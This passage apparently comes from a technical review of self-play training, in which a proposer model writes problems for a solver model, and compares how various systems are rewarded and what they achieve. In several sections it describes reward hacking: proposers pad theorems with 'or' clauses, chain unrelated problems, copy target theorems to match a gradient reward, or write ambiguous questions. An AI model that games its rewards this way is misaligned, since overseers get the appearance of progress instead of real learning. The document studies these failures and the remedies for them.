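To check the labels, a person or a stronger model can answer a random sample of each round's accepted questions. This judge should be free to say that a question has no single answer, because otherwise an ambiguous question looks the same as a wrong label. A sample of 200 estimates label accuracy to within about six points, which is enough to detect R-Zero's fall from 79% to 63% but not a fall from 69% to 63%. A judge with similar training may share the solver's mistakes, so using two different judges is safer. Sampling several answers from a much stronger solver can also help separate difficulty from ambiguity, because its answers should mostly agree when a problem is hard but clear and may be split when the problem is ambiguous. This test misses the ambiguity if the stronger solver always picks the same reading.

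Running a program more times catches rarer randomness. With five runs instead of two, the program that picks one of four words at random would pass only 0.4% of the time. A program that returns an unusual value one time in ten would still pass five runs 59% of the time and ten runs 35% of the time. Each run needs a new process with a different hash seed, or the order of a set may come out the same every time. Repeated runs can't catch a program that is deterministic but too scrambled for the solver to follow, and they can't be used on questions in ordinary language.

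One test for ambiguity is to have another model reword a question in several ways that should preserve its meaning, then have the solver answer each version. If a rewording of the teams question mentions red and blue shirts, the answers should shift sharply toward 20. On a clear but hard problem, the mix of answers should stay about the same. Ten attempts per version are too few, because a change from five matching answers to nine would happen by chance about one time in seven. The test also fails if every rewording preserves the ambiguity. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Pu and colleagues report using it, so its error rate in these systems is unknown.

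Rewording a question could also reveal drift that doesn't show up as disagreement among the solver's answers. Wei and colleagues argue that long self-play is unlikely to preserve ordinary human language, because models that only have to communicate with each other can develop more efficient conventions. A proposer and solver might then agree on what a question means even though a person would find it unclear. The solver's answers would be consistent until an outside model reworded the question in plain language.

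When an interpreter or outside labels supply the true answers, the gap between the solver's agreement rate and its accuracy gives an early warning. In the leak experiment, this gap nearly tripled before test accuracy changed. A system without a checker can measure the gap by mixing a few hundred problems with known answers into each batch. This shows whether the solver has started to agree on wrong answers, but not whether the proposer's own questions are ambiguous. The gap also gives no warning when ambiguous programs undermine a grounded solver, because that solver's reward is its accuracy. Developers should also track accuracy on the type of problem the solver practises, separately from any broader average.

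A more ambitious approach is to measure how much a model can learn from the problems. Liu, Qi and colleagues train a model on them and record how well it predicts each piece of text before learning from it. They then compare this with the trained model's predictions and add up the improvement:

learnable information ≈ sum over tokens of [ln *P*(token | trained model) − ln *P*(token | model before seeing it)]

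Pure noise should add little to the total because training doesn't make it more predictable, and text the model could already predict should also add little. To limit the effect of memorisation, Liu, Qi and colleagues stop where a combined measure that includes the loss on held-out text is lowest. In their runs of Absolute Zero's loop, the total fluctuated widely over training instead of rising, while the solver got worse and the proposer's problems collapsed into a few patterns. The total takes a training run to compute, and they caution that the measure is new and that learnable structure is not always useful. A proposer rewarded for measured improvement would have to pass a similar test during training.

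A problem can pass most of these checks and still be contrived. Wei and colleagues point out that a proposer can chain several unrelated problems and require the solver to get all of them right. If the solver gets each of two clear problems right half the time, it gets the combined problem right a quarter of the time, which is close to Absolute Zero's target. The combined problem has one correct answer and no randomness, but it teaches the solver little that the separate problems would not.

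## Tying proposals to documents, human examples and target problems

A proposer can end up writing mostly contrived problems even when the verifier makes no mistakes. Bailey and colleagues' theorem-proving system, Self-Guided Self-Play, uses the Lean compiler to check every proof, so a wrong answer key can't mislead the solver. But when they rewarded the proposer only for the solver's solve rate, it increasingly wrote long statements that join many claims with "or". They report in one place that these eventually made up over 80% of its output and in another that they made up nearly 100%, compared with under 10% of the theorems the system set out to prove. The conclusions of the proposer's statements also grew to nearly ten times the usual length.

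The statement "A or B or C" is true if any one of its claims is true. A proposer can therefore make a doubtful statement true by adding claims until one of them holds, and the solver has to work out which. That could produce theorems with a middling solve rate and little mathematical content. The solver had far more provable problems to train on, but it proved fewer of Bailey and colleagues' target theorems than under their full method.

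### An unsolved theorem and a judge

The full method uses 3,323 target theorems, mostly machine translations into Lean of existing mathematics problems, from grade school to undergraduate level. In each round, for each theorem that the solver has not yet proved, the proposer writes a simpler one that should help to prove it. The solver makes eight attempts at each original theorem and each new one.

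A judge, which is a frozen copy of the starting model, then scores the new theorem. It rates relevance to the target from 0 to 5 and the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and it sets redundancy to 1 if the theorem has unnecessary premises. A complexity of 3 or 4 makes the whole score zero. Otherwise the score is

relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

with a minimum of zero and a maximum of 8. The system multiplies this score by the failure-rate reward with its batch cut-off.

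A new theorem scores 7 if it is directly useful for its target (relevance 4), has a plain conclusion and contains nothing redundant. If the solver proves it in two of eight attempts, the reward is 7 × 0.75 = 5.25, before the system rescales rewards within the batch. If the proposer joins three unrelated claims with "or", the complexity is 4 and the reward is zero regardless of the solve rate. A plain theorem that is unrelated to the target still scores 4, half the maximum, so the rubric penalizes clumsy statements more than irrelevant ones.

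Bailey and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model already specialised in Lean proofs, for 200 rounds. They fitted a curve to the share of theorems proved and estimated that its limit was 7% higher than for reinforcement learning alone.

After 6.3 million generations, the solver had proved more of the theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model of the same family did with four attempts at each. This comparison favours the solver, a smaller model that had trained on these theorems and used about 1,900 generations for each. Reinforcement learning alone failed to prove 1,346 of the theorems in 4 million generations, and the full system proved almost 10% of these after 8 million. Part of that gain may come from the extra attempts, and part from chance, because the 1,346 theorems are the ones that one particular run missed.

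Most of the method's benefit appears to come from the targets rather than the judge. When Bailey and colleagues removed both, the system did no better than reinforcement learning alone. Its proposer still wrote many problems of suitable difficulty, but they didn't help with the target theorems. Removing only the judge lowered the estimated limit from 67.1% to 65.5%. Bailey and colleagues advise caution about differences below 1.1%, which is how much the estimate varied when they refitted the curve to random halves of the data. A second training run could differ by more, so the drop is only weak evidence that the judge helps, although the full system was ahead throughout training. The judge may matter more in longer runs, since the statements joined by "or" took over only after about 4 million generations.

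Bailey and colleagues also looked at the last 300 theorems the solver proved. As the solver came closer to proving a theorem, it could train on more of the problems written for that theorem. This would happen if the problems served as stepping stones, but also if the solver was just getting better at everything in that area.

The judge required a lot of human work. During a long trial run, Bailey and colleagues read the proposer's output, noted its flaws and rewrote the judge's instructions to penalise them. The final instructions mention conclusions joined by "or". The experiment therefore shows that a language model can suppress a flaw people have already found, but it is weaker evidence that the model would notice a new one. Bailey and colleagues expect that the judge would have to learn too before the method could reach the hardest problems.

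### Solved theorems and formal specifications

An earlier system, Dong and Ma's Self-play Theorem Prover (STP, 2025), starts from theorems the solver has already proved. According to *Bourbaki* (2025), a paper on another theorem prover, STP's proposer writes statements just beyond the solver's current ability, and the solver attempts these along with the original training theorems and learns from the proofs that succeed. A solved theorem is a sensible starting point, but it doesn't determine which new statements the proposer should write. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) reports that STP's statements tend to concentrate on particular topics even when the starting theorems are varied.

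Bailey and colleagues ran STP on their own 3,323 theorems. STP was ahead at first, but Self-Guided Self-Play overtook it after about a million generations. The two systems also train their solvers differently, so the result can't be attributed solely to the choice between solved and unsolved theorems. There is little theory to settle the matter. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) points out that most mathematical analysis of self-play concerns games between opponents, whereas a conjecturer and a prover have different but cooperative roles.

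*Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a growing pool of formal specifications for programs. A formal specification states which inputs a program must accept and what must be true of its output. The solver writes a program in Rust, with a proof where one is needed, and a tool called Verus checks that the program meets the specification for every permitted input. Unit tests, by contrast, check only the inputs someone thought to include. But a specification can be too weak; if it requires only that the output be a sorted list, a program that always returns an empty list passes.

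Wilf and colleagues don't train the proposer's weights. They put 12 specifications from the pool in its prompt, three at each of four difficulty levels, and ask for a new one at a chosen level. A specification is easy if the solver's latest solve rate on it is at least 80%, medium if it is 20% to 80%, hard if it is above zero but below 20%, and impossible if it is zero. The proposer adapts because these labels change as the solver improves. The requested level controls difficulty only loosely, since the solver's average solve rates were 55%, 45% and 36% on problems requested as easy, medium and hard.

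The pool started with 274 specifications derived from human-written problems. A three-billion-parameter solver trained on the growing pool succeeded on 25.3% of first attempts at a separate set of programming tasks, compared with 11.0% for a solver trained only on the original specifications. On a second set, the figures were 16.2% and 11.0%.

Wilf and colleagues then removed one part at a time and averaged nine scores. Training on every solution, whether or not Verus accepted it, lowered the average from 43.3 to 27.9. Varied examples helped this proposer more than difficulty labels did. Showing it the same examples in every round lowered the average to 38.7, while removing the labels lowered it to 40.9. Fresh examples also led to about two and a half times as many distinct problems.

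### Documents that only the proposer sees

Formal specifications and theorems only suit subjects that people can express in a formal language. Documents cover many more. In SPICE, Liu and colleagues show the proposer a passage, and the proposer uses it to write a question and its answer. The solver sees only the question. The passage can let the proposer ask questions whose answers neither role already knows. In R-Zero, the proposer has no reliable way to do this because both roles start with the same knowledge.

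One passage in Liu and colleagues' paper gives the diameters of the Sun and the Moon and the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Early in training, the proposer wrote a question about the Moon's diameter. Later, from the same passage, it wrote a problem about an alien planet with a moon and star of those sizes. The moon is 374,000 km away, and the solver has to find how far away the star must be for a perfect eclipse. The solver can work this out without the passage, because the star is about 400 times as wide as the moon and so must be about 400 times as far away, or roughly 149.7 million km. The closest of the four options is 149.6 million km, the figure in the passage.

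Liu and colleagues instruct the proposer to write questions that someone could answer without the document, but the validity check covers only the format, so it doesn't ensure that every question meets this requirement. A multiple-choice question about a detail that appears nowhere else would leave the solver guessing among four options. With a 25% chance of success and eight attempts, the SPICE reward averages 0.68, compared with 0.91 at a 50% chance. If the solver can rule out two options, the average reward rises to 0.91, even though the solver is still guessing between the other two. The check also wouldn't catch an answer that the proposer misread from the passage.

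Liu and colleagues used 20,000 documents, some mathematical and some on general subjects. These are the averages over eleven benchmarks:

| Starting model | Untrained | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 32.4 |

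SPICE has the highest average for every model, but the size of its lead is uncertain. For the last three models, 16 of SPICE's 33 individual benchmark scores match another score for the same model and benchmark to the decimal. Some ties are likely on tests with few questions, but this many may indicate errors in the results.

A more direct test removed only the documents. The 4B model then scored 40.7, compared with 43.9 with documents. (The main results give 44.9 for what appears to be the same system.) The documents therefore account for about three of the eight or nine points gained.

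The choice of documents also affects what the solver learns. With mathematical documents alone, the 4B model averaged 53.4 in math and 29.8 in general reasoning. With general documents alone, it averaged 44.4 and 37.0. With a mixture of both, it averaged 50.6 and 35.0 and had the best overall average.

### Human examples in the prompt

A developer who already has some good questions can show them to the proposer. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, added this to R-Zero and called the result R-Few. For each proposal, the system picks zero to five human examples at random and puts them in the proposer's prompt. When it picks none, the proposer works as in R-Zero, which leaves it some freedom to explore.

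The human examples come from WebInstruct, a collection of about 232,000 questions and answers from the web. Yu and colleagues used either 1% or 5% of it, roughly 2,300 or 11,600 examples. The solver trains on these examples and the proposer's questions, with extra weight on the human examples. A filter keeps items of medium difficulty from both sources. The averages below cover nine benchmarks. General-Reasoner, the comparison in the last row, trained on the whole collection.

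| System | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% of the examples | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% of the examples | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner, all examples | 54.3 | 56.0 |

The larger model did about as well as General-Reasoner with a twentieth of the human data, while the smaller one scored 3.6 points lower. It is unclear how much of the gain over R-Zero came from better proposals, because the solver also practised on the human examples and none of Yu and colleagues' ablations removes them from the solver's training. The paper's text also describes a term that rewards questions for being similar to the human examples, but the printed reward formula doesn't contain one, so anyone rebuilding the system can't be sure which reward to use.

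The evidence about the questions themselves is clearer. In Yu and colleagues' own run of R-Zero, a measure of how many different word pairs the questions contained fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps. It then rose, but only because the questions had become extremely long, and longer questions contain more word pairs. The questions also became harder for an untrained model, mainly because of their length, according to Yu and colleagues. R-Few's questions became harder while staying about as long and as varied.

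The subject of the examples matters, as it does with documents. When Yu and colleagues drew examples from a single subject, the solver usually improved most in that subject, and mathematics examples also improved it in many other subjects.

### Keeping the problems varied

In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) measured how much repetition R-Zero's penalty misses, since it compares only the wording of questions within a batch. They had GPT-4o compare each new question with the three most similar questions from earlier rounds. The share of new questions that repeated an old one rose from 71% to 84% over R-Zero's training, while the penalty fell.

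R-Diverse compares questions by how they are solved instead of how they are worded. A separate coding model turns each question into a short Python function that would solve it, with generic variables in place of objects such as chickens or cars. Another model converts each function into a list of numbers, which the system uses to compute how similar two functions are. The system can then rate a puzzle about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits as very similar to one about cars and wheels.

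The system keeps every accepted question in a memory and penalises new ones that are too close to it:

penalty = ½ × (highest similarity − 0.5) + ½ × (average similarity − 0.25)

Each bracket counts as zero if it would be negative. The first discourages copies of a particular question, and the second discourages returning to topics the memory already covers well. If a question's closest match has a similarity of 0.9 and the average is 0.35, the penalty is 0.25, which is half the maximum difficulty reward in this system. Old questions also make up 30% of the solver's training data, so it doesn't forget earlier skills.

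On Qwen3-4B-Base, R-Diverse's math average rose in each of five rounds, from 42.6 before training to 52.6. R-Zero peaked in the third round and fell back to 42.9 by the fifth. R-Diverse reached 49.6 without the memory and 50.5 when similarity was based on wording. The share of repeated questions fell from 59% to 53%, so even with the penalty, most questions in the last round resembled earlier ones. The memory also doesn't prevent wrong labels, because R-Diverse still takes the solver's most common answer as correct.

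*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler remedy that needs no second model. It blocks a random 15% or 25% of the proposer's vocabulary in each batch, apart from tokens needed for formatting. This repeatedly removes words from any template the proposer has settled on. If a template depends on 20 different tokens, all of them are available in about 4% of batches when 15% of the vocabulary is blocked, and in 0.3% when 25% is blocked. Because the blocked tokens change with every batch, the proposer also can't settle on a fixed set of substitutes.

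The right amount of blocking depends on the model. After five rounds, the 8B model's average over six math tests rose from 39.4 to 43.8 with heavier blocking and to 41.1 with lighter blocking. The 4B model's average rose from 38.3 to 39.3 with lighter blocking but fell to 36.5 with heavier blocking. More than four fifths of the 8B model's 4.4-point gain comes from three small competition tests, on which scores vary widely between runs.

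More varied questions could simply be worse, so Dineen and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini examine the 8B proposer's final questions. They had trained the solver on the proposer's answers instead of a majority vote, so the last row counts the questions for which the proposer supplied a correct answer.

| Final-round questions | No blocking | 25% blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Of suitable difficulty | 510 | 1,408 |
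| Of these, well posed | 465 (91%) | 1,112 (79%) |
| Of these, with a correct answer | 163 (32%) | 325 (23%) |

Blocking gave the solver twice as many questions with correct answers, but these made up a smaller share of the total. The percentages in both lower rows are shares of the questions of suitable difficulty. Dineen and colleagues also kept only questions whose answers GPT-5-mini confirmed and trained a fresh 4B model on them. The model averaged 41.3 when trained on the questions written under blocking and 38.2 when trained on the others. This is better evidence that the variety itself helped, and it suggests combining blocking with a stronger check on the answers.

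### Whether "zero data" still applies

Even in Absolute Zero and R-Zero, "zero data" covers only the problems and answers used in self-play. Most of the remedies above give up some of this independence:

| System | What guides the proposals | Outside data | Other outside help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Guided Self-Play | Unsolved theorems | 3,323 theorems without proofs | A hand-tuned rubric and 2,048 sample judgements from GPT-4.1 mini |
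| STP | Solved theorems | A set of formal theorems | The Lean compiler |
| Propose, Solve, Verify | Specifications with difficulty labels | 274 specifications | The Verus checker |
| SPICE | Passages of text | 20,000 documents | None during training |
| R-Few | Up to five examples per prompt | About 2,300 or 11,600 questions with answers | A short warm-up on the question format |
| R-Diverse | Distance from earlier questions | None | Two models that compare solutions |
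| Vocabulary dropout | Randomly blocked tokens | None | None |

Of these methods, only vocabulary dropout is fully consistent with the claim. R-Diverse adds no problems, but it judges similarity with two models that were trained on separate data. SPICE needs no questions from people, but its subject matter and answers come from documents that people wrote. R-Few uses human supervision, as stated in the title of its paper.

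Self-Guided Self-Play and Propose, Solve, Verify need human-derived problems but not their solutions. This requirement may add very little work for a developer who is training a model to solve an existing list of unsolved problems. The rubric is harder to reuse in another subject, because a proposer there would probably exploit different flaws, and someone would have to read its output to find them.

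Minimo, an older theorem-proving system, comes closer to using zero data than any of these. It builds up mathematics from axioms alone, and its solver learns from scratch rather than starting from a model pretrained on human text.

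## Paying the proposer for measured improvement

Zhao and colleagues describe Absolute Zero as maximising learning progress, but its reward depends only on the solve rate before the solver trains on the task. Two made-up problems show how far the reward and learning progress can differ. In the counting problem, a short function counts the items in a list but skips every third one, and the solver sometimes forgets to skip. In the squaring problem, a function squares a twelve-digit number hundreds of times, keeping only the last twelve digits each time, and returns whether the sixth digit is odd or even. The solver can't follow the calculation, so it guesses. Each problem has one correct answer, and the solver gets each right half the time, so both earn a reward of 0.5.

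Suppose one copy of the solver practises on counting problems and another on squaring problems, and both then take a test of 200 other programs. The original solver got 60 right. The copy that practised counting gets 70, and the copy that practised squaring still gets 60. Learning progress is five percentage points for counting and zero for squaring.

Testing the solver on other problems prevents memorising one answer from counting as progress, but someone has to choose those problems. The idea of rewarding a teacher for a learner's progress is older than language-model self-play. *Reinforcement Teaching* (Lewandowski, Muslimani and colleagues, 2022) trained a teacher to improve another system's learning and used learning progress to shape the teacher's reward.

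### Training copies of the solver

In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) built SOAR, a proposer–solver system that measures improvement directly. They first had their model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, attempt each problem in three collections of competition mathematics 128 times, and kept only the problems it never solved. They used half of these for training and half for testing. The MATH collection, for example, supplied 359 training problems and 360 test problems.

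The proposer and solver start as copies of the same model. Each training step works as follows:

1. The proposer writes 256 questions with answers. It gets the same general prompt every time and never sees the hard problems.
2. The system divides the questions into four sets of 64. It trains four copies of the solver on each set, for ten updates per copy.
3. Each of the 16 copies attempts 64 problems drawn at random from the hard training problems. The original solver attempts the same 64.
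4. The reward for a set is the average accuracy of its four copies minus the original solver's accuracy. Every question in the set gets this reward.
5. The proposer's update makes questions like those in the better sets more likely, and the system discards the trained copies.

If the original solver gets one of the 64 problems right and the four copies get one, two, two and three, the copies average two, which is one more than the original. Each of the 64 questions in the set then receives a reward of 1/64, or about 0.016, including any that didn't help the solver improve.

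When the average reward over three steps exceeds 0.01, a copy trained on the best question set replaces the original solver. The proposer then has to write questions that help this improved solver. The system saves the question sets that led to these replacements. Sundaram and colleagues tested saved collections of 128 to 256 questions.

To test the saved questions, the researchers trained a fresh solver on both these questions and the hard training problems. The table gives the percentage of hard test problems that the solver solved at least once in 32 attempts, with standard deviations over several runs.

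| Training | MATH | HARP | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 ± 1.3 | 6.4 ± 0.0 | 5.8 ± 1.0 |
| Hard problems only | 9.6 ± 2.6 | 8.2 ± 1.0 | 6.9 ± 2.7 |
| Hard problems and questions from a proposer rewarded for solve rate | 14.1 ± 7.5 | 9.6 ± 2.1 | 9.1 ± 5.2 |
| Hard problems and SOAR's saved questions | 18.9 ± 5.3 | 12.3 ± 2.0 | 12.0 ± 3.0 |
| Hard problems and 128 human-written MATH problems | 21.8 ± 0.9 | 11.9 ± 0.9 | 14.6 ± 1.4 |

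The untrained model solves some of these problems because failing 128 times doesn't mean its success rate is zero. A problem with a true success rate of 0.25% would fail 128 attempts in a row about 73% of the time, and at least one of 32 new attempts would succeed about 8% of the time. The gains also look smaller when the solver has only one attempt. In that case, its success rate on the hard MATH problems was 1.7% with SOAR's questions and 0.5% without them.

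Making four times as many attempts at each hard problem during training raised the MATH result from 9.6% to 12.4%, a smaller gain than SOAR's questions produced. But 128 ordinary MATH problems did better than SOAR's questions on two of the three collections and about as well on the third, so SOAR is most useful when no easier problems are available.

The trained proposer learned to write useful exercises for hard problems that it still couldn't solve. It was no better at solving them than the original model.

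### Varied questions with wrong answers

Sundaram and colleagues trained the comparison proposer in the same loop but with Absolute Zero's failure-rate reward. One of its three training runs went badly wrong, and solvers trained on that proposer's questions made little or no progress on any of the three collections.

The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 check a sample of questions from each source. They also calculated a Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct ideas a set of 128 questions contains.

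| Source of questions | Well posed | Correct answer | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained proposer | 53.6% | 23.2% | 34.9 |
| Proposer rewarded for solve rate | 63.5% | 55.5% | 10.8 |
| Proposer trained with SOAR | 70.0% | 36.5% | 32.0 (MATH), 34.7 (HARP) |
| SOAR's saved questions | 64.6% | 32.8% | 28.3 |

Sundaram and colleagues conclude that a question's structure, including whether it is well posed, matters more than whether its answer is correct. Their data show that a set of questions can be useful even when two thirds of the answers are wrong, but not that well-posed questions are the reason. SOAR's saved questions and those from the solve-rate proposer are almost equally well posed, yet training on the saved questions led to a score 4.8 points higher on MATH. The two sets differ more in variety, which Sundaram and colleagues also suggest as an explanation.

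Wrong answers may also do less harm here than in majority voting. If none of the solver's attempts match the proposer's wrong answer, all properly formatted attempts get nearly the same reward, and the update changes little. The one-third of questions with correct answers could then account for most of the solver's improvement. Training a solver on those questions alone would test this, but Sundaram and colleagues don't report such a run. The solve-rate proposer probably wrote more correct answers because it earns nothing for a question when no attempt matches its answer.

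The comparison also put the solve-rate reward at a disadvantage. Sundaram and colleagues could have scored each question by its own solve rate, but they averaged the rates over each set of 64 questions to match SOAR. They didn't include a repetition penalty like R-Zero's, which might have prevented some of the loss of variety. Their summary says the reward favours a solve rate of about 50%, but the formula they used favours harder questions. With 32 attempts, its expected value peaks at a solve rate of about 11%. A per-question reward that peaks at 50% and penalises repetition would be a stronger baseline.

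### A gain of one problem in 64

SOAR's rewards depend on very few correct answers. Suppose every trained copy has a 2% chance of solving each hard problem. One copy's score on 64 problems then has a standard deviation of about 1.7 percentage points, and the average score of four copies has a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. If all four sets of questions are equally good, the highest-scoring set will typically be about 0.9 points above average by chance, and the update will reinforce its questions.

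A useless set of questions can therefore get a high reward by chance, but it is as likely to get a low one in the next step, so the luck should average out over enough steps. An agreement-based reward, by contrast, is high nearly every time the proposer writes an ambiguous question. A full run of SOAR has at most 200 steps, and therefore 800 set rewards, which may be too few to identify small differences between kinds of question. A useless question is also rewarded whenever the other 63 in its set are good.

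The low starting accuracy can also prevent the reward from penalizing harmful problem sets. If the original solver gets none of the 64 problems right, no reward can be negative, so a set that harms the solver gets the same reward as one that does nothing.

Larger tests and more copies would reduce the noise, but the method already takes a lot of compute. Each step trains 16 copies for ten updates, with eight questions per update and 32 attempts per question, for a total of 40,960 attempts. Measuring the solve rate of the same 256 questions with eight attempts each would take 2,048 attempts. A run training a three-billion-parameter model used 32 high-end GPUs for 48 to 60 hours, or roughly 1,500 to 1,900 GPU-hours. *GASP* (2026), a paper on self-play for programming, also objects that SOAR's reward needs repeated training runs and can be sparse or noisy when the target problems are extremely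 hard. In the talk *Self-improving at the Frontier of Learnability*, Sundaram mentions that new results with an eight-billion-parameter model show the same trends, but gives no figures.

### Predicting the gain from gradients

*CompassPlay* (2026) avoids the extra training runs by using gradients to predict which way training on a problem would move the solver. A model's gradient on a problem lists how its error would change if each weight increased slightly, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. If two problems have similar gradients, a small training step on one should also reduce the error on the other.

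The system calculates the solver's gradient *g* on a proposed problem with a verified solution, and its average gradient *g*ᵣ on a set of reference problems. A small training step of size η on the proposed problem lowers the reference error by about η times the inner product *g* · *g*ᵣ. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

reward = (*g* · *g*ᵣ) / (length of *g* × length of *g*ᵣ)

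The cosine between two gradients is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposed. Suppose the solver had only two weights and the reference gradient were (1, 0). A problem with gradient (2, 1) has an inner product of 2 with the reference and a cosine of 0.89. A problem with gradient (4, 8) has a larger inner product, 4, but a cosine of only 0.45, because most of its effect is unrelated to the reference. In single runs, rewarding the cosine gave final scores two to three points higher than rewarding the inner product.

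The solve rate still acts as a filter, because a problem earns the cosine reward only if the solver gets it right in some but not all of eight attempts. The counting and squaring problems would both pass. If the solver learned nothing about the reference problems from practicing squaring, the gradient from squaring should be close to perpendicular to theirs.

The predicted step differs from the one the solver takes. The gradient describes how the solver would change if it learned to write the verified answer directly, while reinforcement learning strengthens the reasoning that led to correct attempts. In the coding experiments, that answer is only an output, an input or a program, with no reasoning before it. *CompassPlay* also tried gradients estimated from the solver's reinforcement-learning objective. Using them for both the proposed and the reference problems gave lower final scores and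 raised compute use from 93 to 161 GPU-hours.

For coding, the experiments put the cosine reward into Absolute Zero's loop and trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B for 200 steps. The reference was 32 MATH problems with worked solutions, which the proposer never saw. The scores average three coding benchmarks and five mathematics benchmarks, over three runs for each reward:

| Proposer's reward | Coding | Mathematics | GPU-hours |
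|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-play | 46.6 | 40.5 | – |
| Failure rate | 56.9 ± 0.7 | 47.7 ± 1.1 | 71 |
| Cosine | 58.4 ± 0.2 | 50.4 ± 2.9 | 95 |

A single run that trained only the solver reached 55.0 in coding and 48.0 in mathematics.

The 1.5-point coding gain is more than three times its standard error, but the 2.7-point mathematics gain is only about 1.5 times its standard error and could be chance. *CompassPlay* calls the mathematics benchmarks out-of-domain because the solver practises only on programs. However, the reward favours problems whose gradients resemble those of mathematics problems, so any improvement in mathematics is partly by design.

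The cosine reward's advantage is smaller at equal compute because each step takes about 37% longer. After 40 GPU-hours, the failure-rate reward was 1.8 points ahead in coding, but after 69 GPU-hours the cosine reward led by 1.0 point in coding and 0.7 in mathematics.

*CompassPlay* also compares its method with SOAR. SOAR had no public code, so the researchers rebuilt it inside Absolute Zero's loop and ran it once. After 20 steps and 109 GPU-hours, it scored 42.2 in coding and 33.2 in mathematics, below the untrained model. This shows that SOAR is hard to transfer to a new setting, but it is a poor test of the original system because the rebuilt version used one model as both proposer and solver, had a different training objective, and stopped after a tenth as many steps.

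### When the proposer can see the target

The choice of target affects what the proposer learns to write. *CompassPlay*'s second experiment used the 3,323 Lean theorems from Bailey and colleagues' system. The proposer saw a theorem that the solver had already proved and wrote a new theorem. The reference gradient came from the solver's proof of the original theorem.

The proposer can easily match that gradient by repeating the theorem. By the 75th round, 96% of the eligible new theorems were near-copies, and in an earlier check, 77.5% were the original theorem with different names. The researchers therefore multiplied the cosine by 1 − *J*, where *J* is the number of distinct tokens the two statements share, divided by the number in either. A near-copy with a cosine of 0.8 and *J* = 0.9 scores 0.08, while a less similar theorem with a cosine of 0.5 and *J* = 0.3 scores 0.35. With this change,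 fewer than 0.5% of new theorems were near-copies from the 60th round on.

With this correction, the solver proved 2,010 theorems in 93 rounds. With a failure-rate reward, it needed 150 rounds to reach the same total, so the correction saved 40% of the GPU-hours to that point. But the solver proved only 21 more theorems in the remaining 57 rounds, finishing with 2,031 against 2,010 for the failure-rate reward. Each method was run only once.

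Averaged over rounds 15 to 115, the version that mostly copied was still 3.1 theorems ahead of the failure-rate reward, while the corrected version was 13.6 ahead. If a proposer that writes mostly copies does about as well as one rewarded for difficulty, the new theorems may contribute little in this setup. A lead of 13.6 theorems is also only 0.4% of the total.

A proposer copies less when it can't see the target questions. Sundaram and colleagues showed theirs no sample questions, partly because it had often copied them in early trials. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) describes a related problem with AI tutors rewarded for how much a simulated student learns. Whether that reward favours teaching over giving the answer depends on how the researchers measure learning.

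Even if the proposer never sees the target problems, its reward depends only on the solver's progress on them. SOAR would reward the proposer for questions that improved the solver on competition mathematics but made it worse at everything else. Some gains do transfer to other benchmarks. Questions from SOAR's HARP runs raised the result on OlympiadBench from 6.9% to 12.0%, and those from its MATH runs raised it to 10.6%, although all three datasets are competition mathematics. Neither SOAR nor the coding version of *CompassPlay* is a "zero data" system, because both use target problems and answers from outside.

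### Whether each round adds something to learn

Liu, Qi and colleagues propose a measure of learnable information that doesn't depend on a target. Their position paper argues that self-play keeps improving a model only if each round's problems and solutions contain more of this information than the previous round's.

The definition is based on data compression. A round's training text can be sent as a model followed by whatever that model fails to predict. The best model makes the whole message shortest, within a fixed limit on the model's size and computing time. That model's length in bits is the text's learnable information, or *epiplexity*. The length of the rest of the message is the text's *bounded entropy*, which looks random to a learner with those limits.

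A list of coin tosses is nearly all entropy. A varied collection of counting problems has more learnable information, because it contains rules that take some space to describe but make the text much easier to predict. A smaller model might be unable to represent those rules, so the same problems would look like noise.

This definition helps explain how a model can learn from its own output. No new information enters a closed loop, but some problems are much easier to write than to solve. For example, a proposer can multiply two large primes and ask the solver to factor the product, and it already knows the answer because it chose the primes. Learning to solve such problems can turn knowledge the model already has into skills it can use.

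Liu, Qi and colleagues predict that a training loop will level off if the solver improves while the proposer and verifier stay the same, because the problems become too easy. They expect it to level off even with good problems if the model's size and the length of its reasoning are fixed. They also predict that a loop without new outside material will eventually recycle what the model already contains. They expect a fixed collection of documents to run out in the same way, so they want the proposer to look for new material where the solver fails.

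Their main evidence is the fluctuation they found in Absolute Zero's loop, but that fluctuation may come from the measurement. Over nine rounds, the estimates for induction tasks, in thousands of bits, were 76, 77, 459, 460, 77, 77, 462, 77 and 474. They jump between two levels and barely change within each, and the other two task types show the same pattern. Each estimate comes from whichever pass over the training data gives the shortest total message. If two passes are nearly tied, a tiny change in the data could move the estimate from one level to the other. The jumps would then be weak evidence that the problems became more or less informative.

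The same experiment provides simpler evidence for one of the predictions. On abduction tasks, the solver's average reward rose from 0.15 to 0.94. Under Absolute Zero's reward scale, 0.94 means that about 96% of its answers were correct, if the rest were in the right format. The proposer's average reward fell from −0.15 to −0.46 over the same rounds. The problems had become too easy for the solver, which could have been seen from its solve rate alone.

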